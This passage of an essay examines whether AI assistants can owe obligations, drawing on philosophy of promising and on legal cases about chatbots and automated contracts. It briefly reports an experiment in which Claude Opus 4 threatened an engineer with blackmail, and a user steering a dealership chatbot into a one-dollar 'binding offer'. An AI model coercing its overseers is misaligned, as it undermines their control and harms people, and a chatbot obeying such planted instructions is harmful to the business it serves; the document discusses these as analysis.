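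An assistant could pass the burden of the reminder to a scheduling program in this way, and the log would show which of them had it at nine. But passing on a task doesn't normally free the person who promised. If a builder promises to mend a roof and sends a subcontractor who never turns up, the customer can still complain to the builder. Milosevic and Rabhi give a general formula in which any agent can delegate any obligation to any other. This is too permissive, since a father who has promised to attend his daughter's recital can't send a colleague instead.

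When a doctor receives the token for an enrolment decision, she acquires the duty to make it, but she has to form her own intentions about the patient. Legal responsibility stays with the people or organisations the agents act for, so even in this scheme a program can hold a burden without being the party that finally answers for it.

Records can also stop matching what programs can do. Marino and colleagues give the example of a broker who sells goods for their owner. The broker may still have a duty to sell after the goods are gone. If he instead goes bankrupt before the sale, he loses his authority to sell but can still hand the goods in his shop to a buyer, which Marino and colleagues call an "illegitimate ability". Something similar would happen if the woman cancelled her reminder at eight and the company marked the promise as released, but nobody deleted the calendar entry and her phone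 went off at nine during a meeting.

Changing the rules is enough to withdraw a duty, but removing an ability requires changing the system itself, in this case by deleting the calendar entry. Marino and colleagues note that even when duties and abilities match, their test shows only that the holder of a duty could still perform it, not that the holder will.

### Automatic execution and owing

Suppose engineers fixed all of this, so that the assistant schedules every reminder it promises, the register of promises is always accurate, and the notifications always arrive. The woman could then rely on the assistant completely, but it wouldn't follow that it owed her anything.

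A register of promises is evidence of what somebody owes. Wiping an entry by mistake would not free the debtor from the obligation, and listing a lamp as the debtor would not make the lamp owe anything. Some registers also help create the rights they record. In England, for example, the buyer of registered land becomes its legal owner only when the registry enters the change. But the law gives the entry that effect, and only for parties that can own land.

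Doing something automatically is also different from owing it. A tenant who sets up a standing order with her bank no longer has to remember the rent, but she still owes it if the bank's software fails one month. If she mistypes the account number, the software may work flawlessly for a year while paying a stranger who is owed nothing. Similarly, "smart contracts", which are programs that move money automatically when a condition holds, can make an outcome nearly certain, but whether anybody owed that outcome depends on what people agreed.

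Marino and colleagues remark that duties and powers are meaningful only because an agent that can act might not. But even if a program is certain to act, it doesn't follow that it can't owe anything, since a friend who is certain to ring at nine still owes the call she promised. She differs from a standing order for rent in what would follow if the call or the payment didn't happen. She would have let somebody down, and that person could ask her to explain herself and make up for it. A standing order that fails is merely faulty, and the tenant takes the matter up with the bank.

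If an outage stops the scheduling program from sending the woman's reminder, the program has nothing left to do once the time for the reminder has passed. She has missed her phone call and may want an explanation, an apology or some money back. An engineer could add a routine that detects the failure, sends an apology and refunds a month's fee. Customers would probably welcome this, but the company would pay the refund.

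## Whether any architecture could bear an obligation

When a reminder fails, the company gives the refund, and it might seem that better engineering could change this. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, already sees some reason to look beyond the company. He argues that treating a chatbot as somebody's proxy leaves gaps in which nobody suitable can answer for what it said, and responsibility then seems to belong to the chatbot itself. For him, either chatbots don't speak at all or people need a broader notion of responsibility. But engineers might also build a machine that satisfies the notion people already have.

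### Three claims about what machines cannot do

Someone who says that AI can't owe anybody anything could mean any of these:

- **Present systems** can't bear obligations.
- **Language models as a type** can't, however much they improve.
- **No machine** can, whatever its design.

Most of the experimental evidence concerns present systems. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, for example, smaller models kept acting on promises after the promisees had released them. Nearly all the models also resumed a released promise when a bystander told them to. But a written rule and a ledger of the agent's own promises corrected much of this, so these failures are weak evidence of what a whole type of system could ever do.

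Sambrotta seems to go further, since he says that language models lack normative status and that this is more than a shortcoming in their architecture or training. But he limits his conclusion to current models and allows that later ones may narrow the gap.

A claim about a type of system needs evidence that holds for every system of that type. Millière and Buckner separate the properties a model has before training, such as its architecture and learning objective, from those that researchers can discover only by studying it after training. Some limits do follow from the architecture alone. Mathematicians have proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot solve certain computational problems under stated constraints, unless engineers alter the network or the way they run it. Nobody has proved anything similar about promising. Tiehen's argument has the right form,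 because it starts from what standard language models learn from. Even if it succeeded, it would not cover machines that learn about causes by acting and observing the results. It is also unclear whether the type covers only the bare model, which can't retain a promise overnight, or the whole assistant, which includes a runtime that can.

An argument that no machine could bear an obligation needs a premise that is true of every artefact, for instance that only living things are conscious and only conscious things can have obligations. Fenoglio's description of normative standing as something that "no architectural provision can confer" is not such a premise, though it can look like one. He means that no design is sufficient for standing, which is compatible with some machine having it. Similarly, a woman can be a judge even though nothing in her anatomy makes her one.

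### A stake in the outcome

The philosopher John Haugeland complained that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn. *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms* (Browning and LeCun, 2023) describes chatbots as oblivious to the social pressures that shape how people use language. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) connects Haugeland's complaint with trust. People trust each other partly because they expect others to have a stake in respecting shared norms and to answer for violations. A driverless car may represent the rule against running red lights and make choices that match human values without being able to bear the consequences of breaking the rule.

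As with the sanctionability that Butlin and Viebahn require for assertion, a debtor plausibly has to be the kind of thing for which matters can go well or badly, but doesn't need a stake in keeping each particular promise.

Engineers can supply part of a stake by giving a system money that it forfeits when it breaks a promise. Training can then make the system protect the money, for example by planning ahead and turning down work it might not finish. If caring about something consists of behaving this way across many situations, training can produce a stake. If caring also requires that the loss feel bad, the system must be conscious to have a stake, and giving it money won't make it conscious.

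### Binding oneself by reasons

Gubelmann uses Kant to argue that language models cannot perform speech acts. Speech acts are actions, actions require intentions, and an intention serves the agent's own goal. Kant contrasted mechanisms with organisms. A watch has only the purpose its maker gave it, whereas even a single cell sustains itself by maintaining its membrane and taking in energy. Gubelmann thinks this primitive kind of goal is a precursor to the moral autonomy that makes people answerable for what they do.

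He also proposes testing whether we can sensibly distinguish a system's malfunctions from its deliberate wrongs. Suppose somebody asks ChatGPT how to hunt deer and gets useless advice. To credit ChatGPT with an intention, we would have to be able to ask sensibly whether it had malfunctioned or had misled the hunter to protect the deer. Protecting deer would also have to be ChatGPT's own goal rather than a safety measure its developers had added.

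The test no longer gives such a clear answer. When Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer with blackmail in Anthropic's experiment, it would have been odd to call this a malfunction, like a watch running slow, because the threat suited the situation and served a goal. Gubelmann could reply that the goal came from the training or the instructions. But people's goals have outside sources too. A father's wish to see his children thrive is his own even though it owes a good deal to evolution.

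Self-maintenance is also an odd requirement for making promises, since bacteria maintain themselves but can't promise anything, and a hunger striker who has stopped maintaining himself still can. Gubelmann himself notes that language models have begun to separate capacities that Kant grouped together, because they find their own ways of solving problems without keeping themselves alive. He concedes that this makes it harder to insist that moral autonomy requires a living body.

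His argument therefore supports a claim about current language models. It extends to all machines only by definition, because he would no longer call a system artificial if it acquired goals of its own, so "no machine can speak" would remain true whatever engineers built.

Promising seems to need something narrower, the ability to treat one's past word as a reason not to do what one would now prefer. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) ties responsibility to being the author of one's actions, which means being able to endorse, revise and answer for them. It contrasts this with a thin kind of normativity that applies to anything whose outputs, such as predictions, people can mark right or wrong. Picking a token partly at random is not choosing, but concluding that a system built on such picks can't choose would be much like inferring what a model can do from how it was trained, which Millière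 and Buckner warn against.

Hobbes argued that a person bound only to himself isn't bound at all, because whoever can bind can also release. Promises avoid this problem by giving someone else the power of release. A designer can copy that arrangement by building a register of an assistant's promises that only the person promised can clear. But the register would only stop the assistant from deleting an entry. To bind itself, the assistant would have to give the entry weight when a more rewarding task came along, and be able to explain why. Whether it does so depends mostly on training, and researchers can test for it by offering the more rewarding task.

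### Being held to account by another person

Suppose a van is blocking the woman's drive. She could pay the driver to move it, or mention that a traffic warden is coming. She could also tell him to move it because it is her drive. She would then be making a demand she has the authority to make, and he would owe her some response. Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, calls reasons of this kind "second-personal". They always make the person addressed answerable to the speaker, at least for considering the demand. Schaab's *Kant and the Second Person* quotes Darwall's statement that their validity depends on "presupposed authority and accountability relations between persons". According to a review of Darwall's book *The Second-Person Standpoint*, he holds that promises involve such a relation and, more boldly, that being under any moral obligation just is being accountable to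 others.

For this, the driver must be able to move the van because the woman has the right to demand it, and not only because he fears a fine. The workplace experiments tested a small part of this competence, since a system that obeys whoever spoke last doesn't recognise anybody's authority. The written rule helped, so design and training can evidently supply at least the ability to distinguish the person who was promised something from a bystander. It is harder to test whether a system follows the rule because it recognises the woman's claim or only because the rule is in its instructions.

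The relation also requires authority on both sides, and Darwall and Fenoglio disagree about its source. For Darwall, anyone who can take part in making and answering such demands already has this authority, so a machine with the full competence would have it even if everybody ignored the machine. For Fenoglio, authority comes only with a place in a shared practice, so what a machine lacks is at least partly a matter of how people treat it.

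If Darwall is right, the relation would be mutual. An assistant that owed the woman an explanation for a missed reminder could also object if she had given it the wrong time and then blamed it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) sets out a research agenda for software agents that would give accounts, demand them from others and use the process to improve. Engineers could probably build an agent that made such demands, but that wouldn't change most people's feeling that they owe a chatbot nothing, as in Almotahari's browser tab example.

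### Consciousness

*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an experimental study of how people blame artificial agents, cites Mosakas's view that such agents cannot behave ethically because ethical behavior requires consciousness. Consciousness might matter because, without it, a system may not be hurt by a penalty or understand why a broken promise matters to the person who relied on it.

A tenant under anaesthetic still owes her rent, so a debtor doesn't have to be conscious all the time to have an obligation. A company owes money without ever being conscious, as far as anyone can tell. People who think obligations require consciousness can reply that the tenant was conscious when she signed the lease and that a company has conscious people working for it.

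Consciousness is the clearest case of a possible requirement for obligation that no design could guarantee. As Sambrotta points out, nobody can infer it from a system's outputs alone, and philosophers don't agree on what else would establish it. Engineers might produce a conscious machine and be unable to prove it. If consciousness were required for obligation, a machine could owe someone something without that person having any way to find out. That doesn't refute the requirement, but it makes it a poor rule for a practice meant to let people know what they can count on.

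### Brandom on building a speaker

Brandom gave a different reason for doubt in *Between Saying and Doing* (2008). He asked whether an algorithm could combine abilities that don't involve language into the ability to talk, the way a pupil who can multiply and subtract can do long division by following a list of steps.

1. The target is what he calls an autonomous discursive practice, a way of using language that someone could have without any other. It has to include making claims and giving reasons for them.
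2. On the view he opposes, which he calls AI functionalism, some set of simpler abilities would do the job. A creature without language could have each of them, and an algorithm could combine them into the ability to talk.
3. Anyone who gives reasons must be able to update their beliefs. Learning one thing may require them to reconsider others, and almost any belief can bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs.
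4. Language makes endless irrelevant properties available. Jerry Fodor's example was the "fridgeon", defined as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning on the fridge changes every particle in the universe in this respect, and a sensible thinker takes no notice.
5. A creature without language can't choose to ignore such properties, because it can't consider them in the first place. So the skill of ignoring the right ones isn't among the simpler abilities, and an algorithm has nothing to build it from.

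Brandom contrasted algorithms with training. In training, a teacher responds to a pupil's attempts, and the pupil adjusts until most of them are correct. Nobody can write down the steps in advance, and success depends on what kind of creature the pupil is. Children learn to talk this way, so his doubt about algorithms did not extend to every way of acquiring language.

*A Defence of AI Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* replies that creatures without language also have to update their beliefs holistically. A fox that finds a trap on its usual path may change its route, its hunting hours and its view of the farmer, and leave everything else unchanged. If the fox can do this, functionalists may count its skill among the simpler abilities. Brandom could answer that the fox never had any fridgeons to ignore. But people probably don't spend any effort ignoring them either,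 because fridgeons don't come up outside philosophy.

Trained networks are awkward for Brandom's contrast because they fit both sides. Engineers don't write a network's rules for using words; it develops its skills through repeated attempts and corrections. Once trained, though, it runs as an algorithm made of additions and multiplications, which a pocket calculator can do without any language. If such a network could talk in Brandom's full sense, its talking would consist of abilities that don't involve language, combined by an algorithm.

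Brandom could object that arithmetical operations aren't the kind of abilities he meant. He could also deny that the network talks in the full sense, since it doesn't undertake commitments. His argument from updating no longer gives much support to that denial. A chatbot that learns the depot will be shut on Friday can revise its delivery advice without considering irrelevant facts about the particles in anybody's fridge. Whether it is committed to the advice is a separate question, which a theory of how to ignore irrelevant properties can't settle. Even if the argument had worked, it would have counted only against programs that people write step by step, because Brandom left open the possibility of training a machine instead.

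### Companies as debtors

Companies can owe debts, so anyone who thinks a debtor must have a single conscious mind has to explain how. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, suggests thinking of a company as an artificial intelligence whose hardware is social instead of electronic. He is interested in responsibility gaps, such as the one that followed the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in the English Channel in 1987, which killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company that ran the ferry was sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody bore legal responsibility that seemed to match the disaster. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible might have closed the gap.

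He doesn't think that a gap is enough to make something responsible. A hurricane may do enormous damage for which hardly anyone is to blame, and the hurricane still isn't to blame for it. He sets three conditions:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right or permissible and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
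- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet these conditions through its compliance department, ethics committee and rules for making decisions. Outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons in reply, which makes it what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls "conversable". The conditions don't include consciousness. List thinks consciousness might give a machine a stronger moral status, but he regards conscious machines as very hypothetical.

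A company can even hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose three directors agree that the company owes the woman a refund if and only if the assistant spoke for the company, she relied on what it said, and the company could have prevented the failure.

| | Spoke for the company? | She relied on it? | Preventable? | Refund owed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
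| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The majorities in the bottom row contradict one another, given what the directors have agreed. If the company votes on the three conditions and accepts what follows, it will conclude that it owes the refund, although every director thinks it doesn't. Formal results that List cites show that a group can sometimes be consistent only by diverging from its members' views in this way.

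The comparison with machines begins to fail because each director understands what a refund is and has a reason for her vote, whereas no component of a neural network needs to understand anything. List acknowledges a related difference, which is that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. He thinks this makes the machine's agency, if anything, more separate from theirs, much as parents help to make their children who they are but aren't normally responsible for what those children do as adults. He also considers the objection that companies are conversable only because their members are. He replies that what matters is whether the whole can respond to reasons, by whatever mechanism, and that a machine would need a different mechanism from a company's.

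This answer would be more persuasive with an example of the different mechanism. Companies show that a debtor doesn't need a body, a single mind or a consciousness of its own. But every company that has paid a debt had people who could see that it was due, so companies can't show that an obligation could exist without such people on the debtor's side. List didn't claim that any AI system in 2021 was truly conversable. Chatbots have since become much better at exchanging reasons, but they are much less reliable at acting on them.

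List proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to bear responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that requiring moral machines is too onerous, because building them is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to other parties can fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold a group responsible.

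### A system with all the parts

Suppose engineers build an assistant with a lasting identity and allow only one copy to act at a time. It keeps a register of its promises, and only the person who received a promise can clear it. The register leaves out promises in emails the assistant drafts for users because, as Ololade and Galvis note, such text doesn't commit the agent itself. A scheduler lets the assistant send the reminders it promises. It holds £10,000 that it can lose and that its makers can't withdraw. A public record of kept and broken promises affects how much work the assistant gets, and it learns from each breach.

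The assistant promises the woman a reminder at nine, but a network failure stops it from sending one. At ten past, it tells her what happened, apologises and pays her £20 from its own fund. Its rating drops. From then on it schedules every reminder through two separate networks. This time the company hasn't paid for the failure, and the assistant has changed its conduct because of it.

Now suppose that on another evening a second customer offers the assistant £30 for the computing time it needs for the woman's next reminder. It expects a 90 per cent chance that she will claim her £20 if the reminder doesn't come, and expects the damage to its reputation to cost £5 in lost work. Breaking the promise would cost it

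0.9 × £20 + £5 = £23

so it would come out £7 ahead. If its training had taught it only to protect its money and reputation, it would take the offer. A system with the same parts and different training might ask the woman whether she minded, and turn the offer down if she did. Doubling the compensation would make the first system keep this promise too, but only until somebody offered more than £41.

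A ruthless trader who reasons like the first system still owes what he has promised, so the calculation doesn't prove that the system owes nothing. But the trader can understand the complaint that he has let someone down, even if it doesn't move him. The fund and the rating give the system something to lose, but it could respond to both without understanding that complaint. Finding out whether it understands would require examining its internal workings and how it handles offers, objections and requests for release across many cases.

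A further difficulty is that if the makers can retrain the assistant overnight to disregard its promises, it is doubtful that it has the control List requires. He says that people who have been brainwashed don't bear full responsibility for what they do. But a machine that its makers can't correct is dangerous, so making the assistant better able to bear obligations could also make it less safe. A compromise could follow company law, which lets shareholders wind up a company but requires its creditors to be paid before the shareholders get anything. Makers could keep the power to shut the assistant down, provided that they first honoured or settled its promises.

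The table applies the main accounts to this system. None of these writers discusses it, so most verdicts are inferences from their general requirements, and the last column shows which ones are.

| Account | Could the system owe the reminder? | What the answer depends on | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searle | Probably not | Whether anything except a conscious person can recognise a duty as a reason | Inferred |
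| Gilbert | Possibly | Whether something in it works like a decision to be jointly committed | Inferred |
| Brandom | Possibly | Whether it and the people around it hold each other to what they say | Inferred |
| Butlin and Viebahn | Only if it has interests | Whether losing money and work is bad for it | Inferred from their condition for assertion |
| Tiehen | Not if it is a standard language model | Whether learning from breaches gives it an understanding of causes | Inferred |
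| Gubelmann | Not while its goals come from its makers | Whether it acquires goals of its own, in which case he wouldn't call it artificial | Inferred |
| Darwall | Yes, if it is competent | Whether it can accept the woman's demand because it is hers to make | Inferred |
| Fenoglio | Not because of its parts | Whether future institutions could give it a position in the practice | Stated for artificial systems in general |
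| List | Yes, in principle | Whether it has moral agency, knowledge and control | Stated for AI systems in general; inferred for this one |
| Leibo and colleagues | Yes, if a community assigns it the duty | Whether people can identify it, communicate with it and sanction it | Inferred |

Searle's doubt and Gubelmann's definition are the main obstacles that better training and new institutions couldn't remove, but neither proves that no machine could owe anything. If the assistant regularly turned down better offers because the woman had a claim on it, could explain this to her, and belonged to a practice in which people held it to its word, it would be fair to ask those who still denied that it owed her anything what else an obligation requires. Some would say consciousness, and they might be right. In the meantime, the £10,000 would need an owner that a court recognises, which today would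 normally be a person or a company.

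## How the law assigns responsibility for what AI systems say and do

The law doesn't currently let software own money, owe debts or be sued. Judges therefore have to decide which person or company is responsible when a chatbot tells somebody something false, a program agrees to a bad deal, or an AI system breaks into someone's computers.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline would not consider requests made after the trip.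 Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the lower rate within a week. The airline refused, though one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision from British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated this as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly telling somebody something false that they reasonably rely on to their cost. It has five parts, and he found all of them:

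1. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. The statement about refunds was wrong.
3. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt relied on the statement, and this was reasonable. Nothing on the website suggested that the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, and customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another.
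5. Moffatt lost money by relying on it.

According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Tribunal member Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, a claim that people often attribute to the airline itself. He called it "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was just part of the website, so it made no difference whether the information came from the chatbot or an ordinary page. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, since employers are generally liable for what their employees carelessly tell customers at work.

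Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give damages of C$670.88, so two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.) The damages were meant to be the difference between the full fares and the bereavement fares, which is also what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's reply. But Rivers didn't need to find that anyone had promised a refund, because a false statement about the procedure was enough. He could hold the airline responsible for that statement without deciding whether the airline had asserted it through the chatbot, as the proxy view of assertion holds.

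The decision is famous but carries little legal weight, because a small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts. The legal academic Steve Hedley (2024), in a message to other lawyers headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Air Canada had given the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a better-prepared airline might have had more success. Rivers also found the airline careless without any evidence about what care it had taken. Partly for this reason, the law firm DLA Piper suggests in *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) that courts may in effect be making companies liable for chatbots on their own websites whether or not the companies were careless (strict liability).

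### Other companies' chatbots

A German court with more authority has reached a similar result. According to DLA Piper, a chatbot on the website of two cosmetic doctors, known on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, falsely described them as specialists in aesthetic medicine, and a consumer organisation sued for misleading advertising. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and ordered the doctors to stop the false claims, regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice because no court had dealt with the issue before.

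In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to scams. Search engines have usually had some protection from liability because they only point to what other people have written. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the judges gave three reasons for denying Google that protection: the summaries are in their own words, they contained claims that were in none of the sources, and victims would otherwise have no remedy. The judges issued an interim injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was preparing to appeal.

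Their second reason matters if we think of a language model as a library. A library doesn't usually write new accusations and put them on the shelf. If a summary makes a claim that nobody had made before, the victim has no earlier author to sue.

Google also argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The Munich judges weren't persuaded, but a similar argument had worked in the United States a year earlier. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon found that the claim was false. The cases also differ in that Walters wanted damages but couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had lost anything, while the publishers mainly wanted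 Google to stop. Another American case may test the argument again, since Google failed in July 2026 to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed (Claims Journal, 2026, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*).

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

None of these cases involved a promise, but one in China did. In 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted. According to City News Service, a Chinese news outlet, it then wrote: "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." It also suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for only 9,999 yuan and lost.

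The judgment itself isn't public. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise the court's reasoning in an article on the website CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The judges considered three ways in which the chatbot's words might have bound somebody:

- **The chatbot itself.** Chinese law recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as able to express a binding intention, so the chatbot could not.
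- **The company, through the chatbot.** The chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey an offer of compensation.
- **The company, because Liang relied on it.** Given how unpredictable such systems are, he couldn't reasonably take the reply as a commitment by the company.

The court then decided that the company had not been careless, because it had shown clear notices that answers might be wrong and had used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy. Liang had also failed to show any real loss. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

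The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions both treat the chatbot as incapable of owing anything. They differ on whether the company is responsible, but they conflict less than they appear to because the facts were different. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to explain its own fares, which it could easily check. The Chinese company offered a chatbot that would answer questions about nearly anything, and it had no policy of paying people 100,000 yuan for wrong answers about universities. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about refunds has good reason to expect the airline to stand by the answer. Liang had much less reason to expect the company to honor the chatbot's offer, and a human employee who made him the same offer in the middle of an argument might not have bound the company either.

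| Case | What the AI system produced | Result | Standing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia | Wrong rule about refunds | Airline pays damages | Doesn't bind other courts |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | False accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI not liable | Trial-court ruling |
| Liang's case, Hangzhou | An invented campus and a promise to pay | Developer not liable | Final |
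| Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, Hamm | False professional titles | Order to stop | Further appeal allowed |
| Publishers v. Google, Munich | False links to scams | Interim order to stop | Google planned to appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google, United States | Allegedly false statements about Starbuck | Google failed to have the case dismissed | No ruling on liability |

Many countries have no ruling on the issue. In South Africa, for example, no reported case had tested it by October 2026, according to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*. They expect judges there to find the Canadian reasoning attractive.

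### Contracts that no person reads

Companies have long let software make contracts for them. If a café's stock program detects overnight that beans are low and orders 50 kilos from a roaster's sales program at that night's price, the café owes the money even though everyone involved is asleep.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has enacted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms they had reached. A program and a human customer can also form a contract. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that a contract is not invalid merely because electronic agents made it, so long as their actions are legally attributable to the person it would bind.

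That last condition matters most, because these statutes only remove the objection that no human agreed to the particular deal. Other law has to determine who is bound by it. The 1999 act's drafters regarded a program as a tool and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They foresaw that programs might one day act with more autonomy, and left it to judges to adapt the law. Under the act, a person who mistakenly orders 100 kilos instead of 10 can usually cancel if the website gave no chance to correct the mistake and they report it promptly without having used the goods. The act gives no matching right to a company whose own program makes the error.

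The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. The Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the party identified by the procedure agreed in the contract, or otherwise to the party that used the system for that purpose. This applies even when the action is surprising. But the other side can't rely on the action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that it was unexpected.

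In December 2023, a visitor told a Californian car dealership's chatbot to agree with everything he said and to add that each reply was a legally binding offer. He then got it to agree to sell him a large Chevrolet for one dollar. The dealer didn't hand over the car. The visitor obviously knew that the dealer had never meant to offer it at that price, because he had told the chatbot what to say.

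### Whose knowledge counted in Quoine

In most disputes it is harder to establish what anyone knew. *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned trades between programs on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a mistake by Quoine cut its pricing software off from outside market data, and orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then automatically closed out some traders who had borrowed money, buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at whatever price was available. The only offers to sell came from a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm. Maxime Boonen, who had written most of the program, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when it lacked enough data. The going rate at the time of the trades was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

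B2C2 sold about 309 ether this way:

309 × 10 = 3,090 bitcoin, against 309 × 0.04 ≈ 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void under the rule that voids a contract if one side is fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knows this. But the programs had traded while nobody was watching, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted and at what time.

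The majority reasoned that for a program that always gives the same output for the same input, the relevant state of mind is the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until it made the contract. The programmer, Boonen, had chosen the figure of 10 to protect his firm and had not expected it to catch traders who were making a mistake. The majority also thought the traders had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the sales. B2C2 won by four judges to one.

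Jonathan Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what a reasonable and honest trader would have thought on learning about the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, and Mance thought the law should then have let Quoine undo the trades.

The majority's method worked because Boonen had typed the number 10 into the program. It would be much less helpful if a language model had negotiated the price, since nobody at the company would have chosen that price or perhaps even imagined it, and the developers might never have thought about ether at all. Mance's approach would be easier to apply to a language model, because it requires only a person who hears about the deal and can recognise that it makes no sense. The trial judge had limited his own reasoning to programs that follow fixed steps and left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence.

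The majority and the dissent both examined a human mind and didn't ask what the software understood. That was sensible for B2C2's program, which had less semantic competence than a chatbot, but it is less obviously sensible for an AI negotiator whose written reasoning included "this buyer has obviously made a mistake". A judge could probably treat that text as a record the company possessed and should have acted on, like an unread letter in its office, without having to decide whether the system had known anything.

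### Software that exceeds its instructions

Such programs are not agents in the legal sense, although engineers call them "agents" and the 1999 act calls them "electronic agents". The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent acts for the principal, under the principal's control, and owes the principal loyalty. The *Restatement* classes programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody anticipated.

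Heaton reports an essay on the Munich ruling in which the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should adopt the everyday usage and treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. This would usually lead to the same result, since a company is responsible for its tools as well as its staff, but the result would differ when the agent exceeds its authority.

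Suppose the parcel depot lets its clerks offer compensation of up to £20, and Omar offers Ruth £200.

1. A lawyer would first ask whether the depot had actually given Omar authority to offer that much. It had not.
2. The depot may still be bound by *apparent* authority, if its own conduct gave Ruth good reason to think that Omar could make the offer, for example by calling him the claims manager. It would then owe her £200 and could try to recover the excess from Omar.
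3. If she had no such reason, the depot owes her nothing unless it decides to adopt the offer. But she can normally claim against Omar for having implied that he had authority when he didn't.

If a chatbot took Omar's place, a judge would probably still consider what Ruth could reasonably believe, as the Hangzhou judges did with Liang. If her belief was reasonable, the depot pays and has no agent to recover the money from, though it may have a claim against the software supplier. If her belief was unreasonable, she gets nothing, because there is no agent to sue. The lack of an agent therefore doesn't usually free the principal from liability, but it does remove one possible defendant.

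In practice Omar might not have £180 to spare, so the loss may be small. The loss matters more when an AI system can commit a company to millions, so the company then has good reason to build limits into the software itself and not only into its instructions.

### When an AI system causes harm

AI systems can also cause harm that doesn't involve a contract, such as by breaking into a computer or injuring somebody. In California, a law passed in 2025, AB 316, applies when people who say an AI system harmed them sue whoever developed, modified or used it. As DLA Piper explains, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether other people share the blame.

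Defendants who are barred from arguing that the AI acted on its own may still argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The same evidence may support both arguments.

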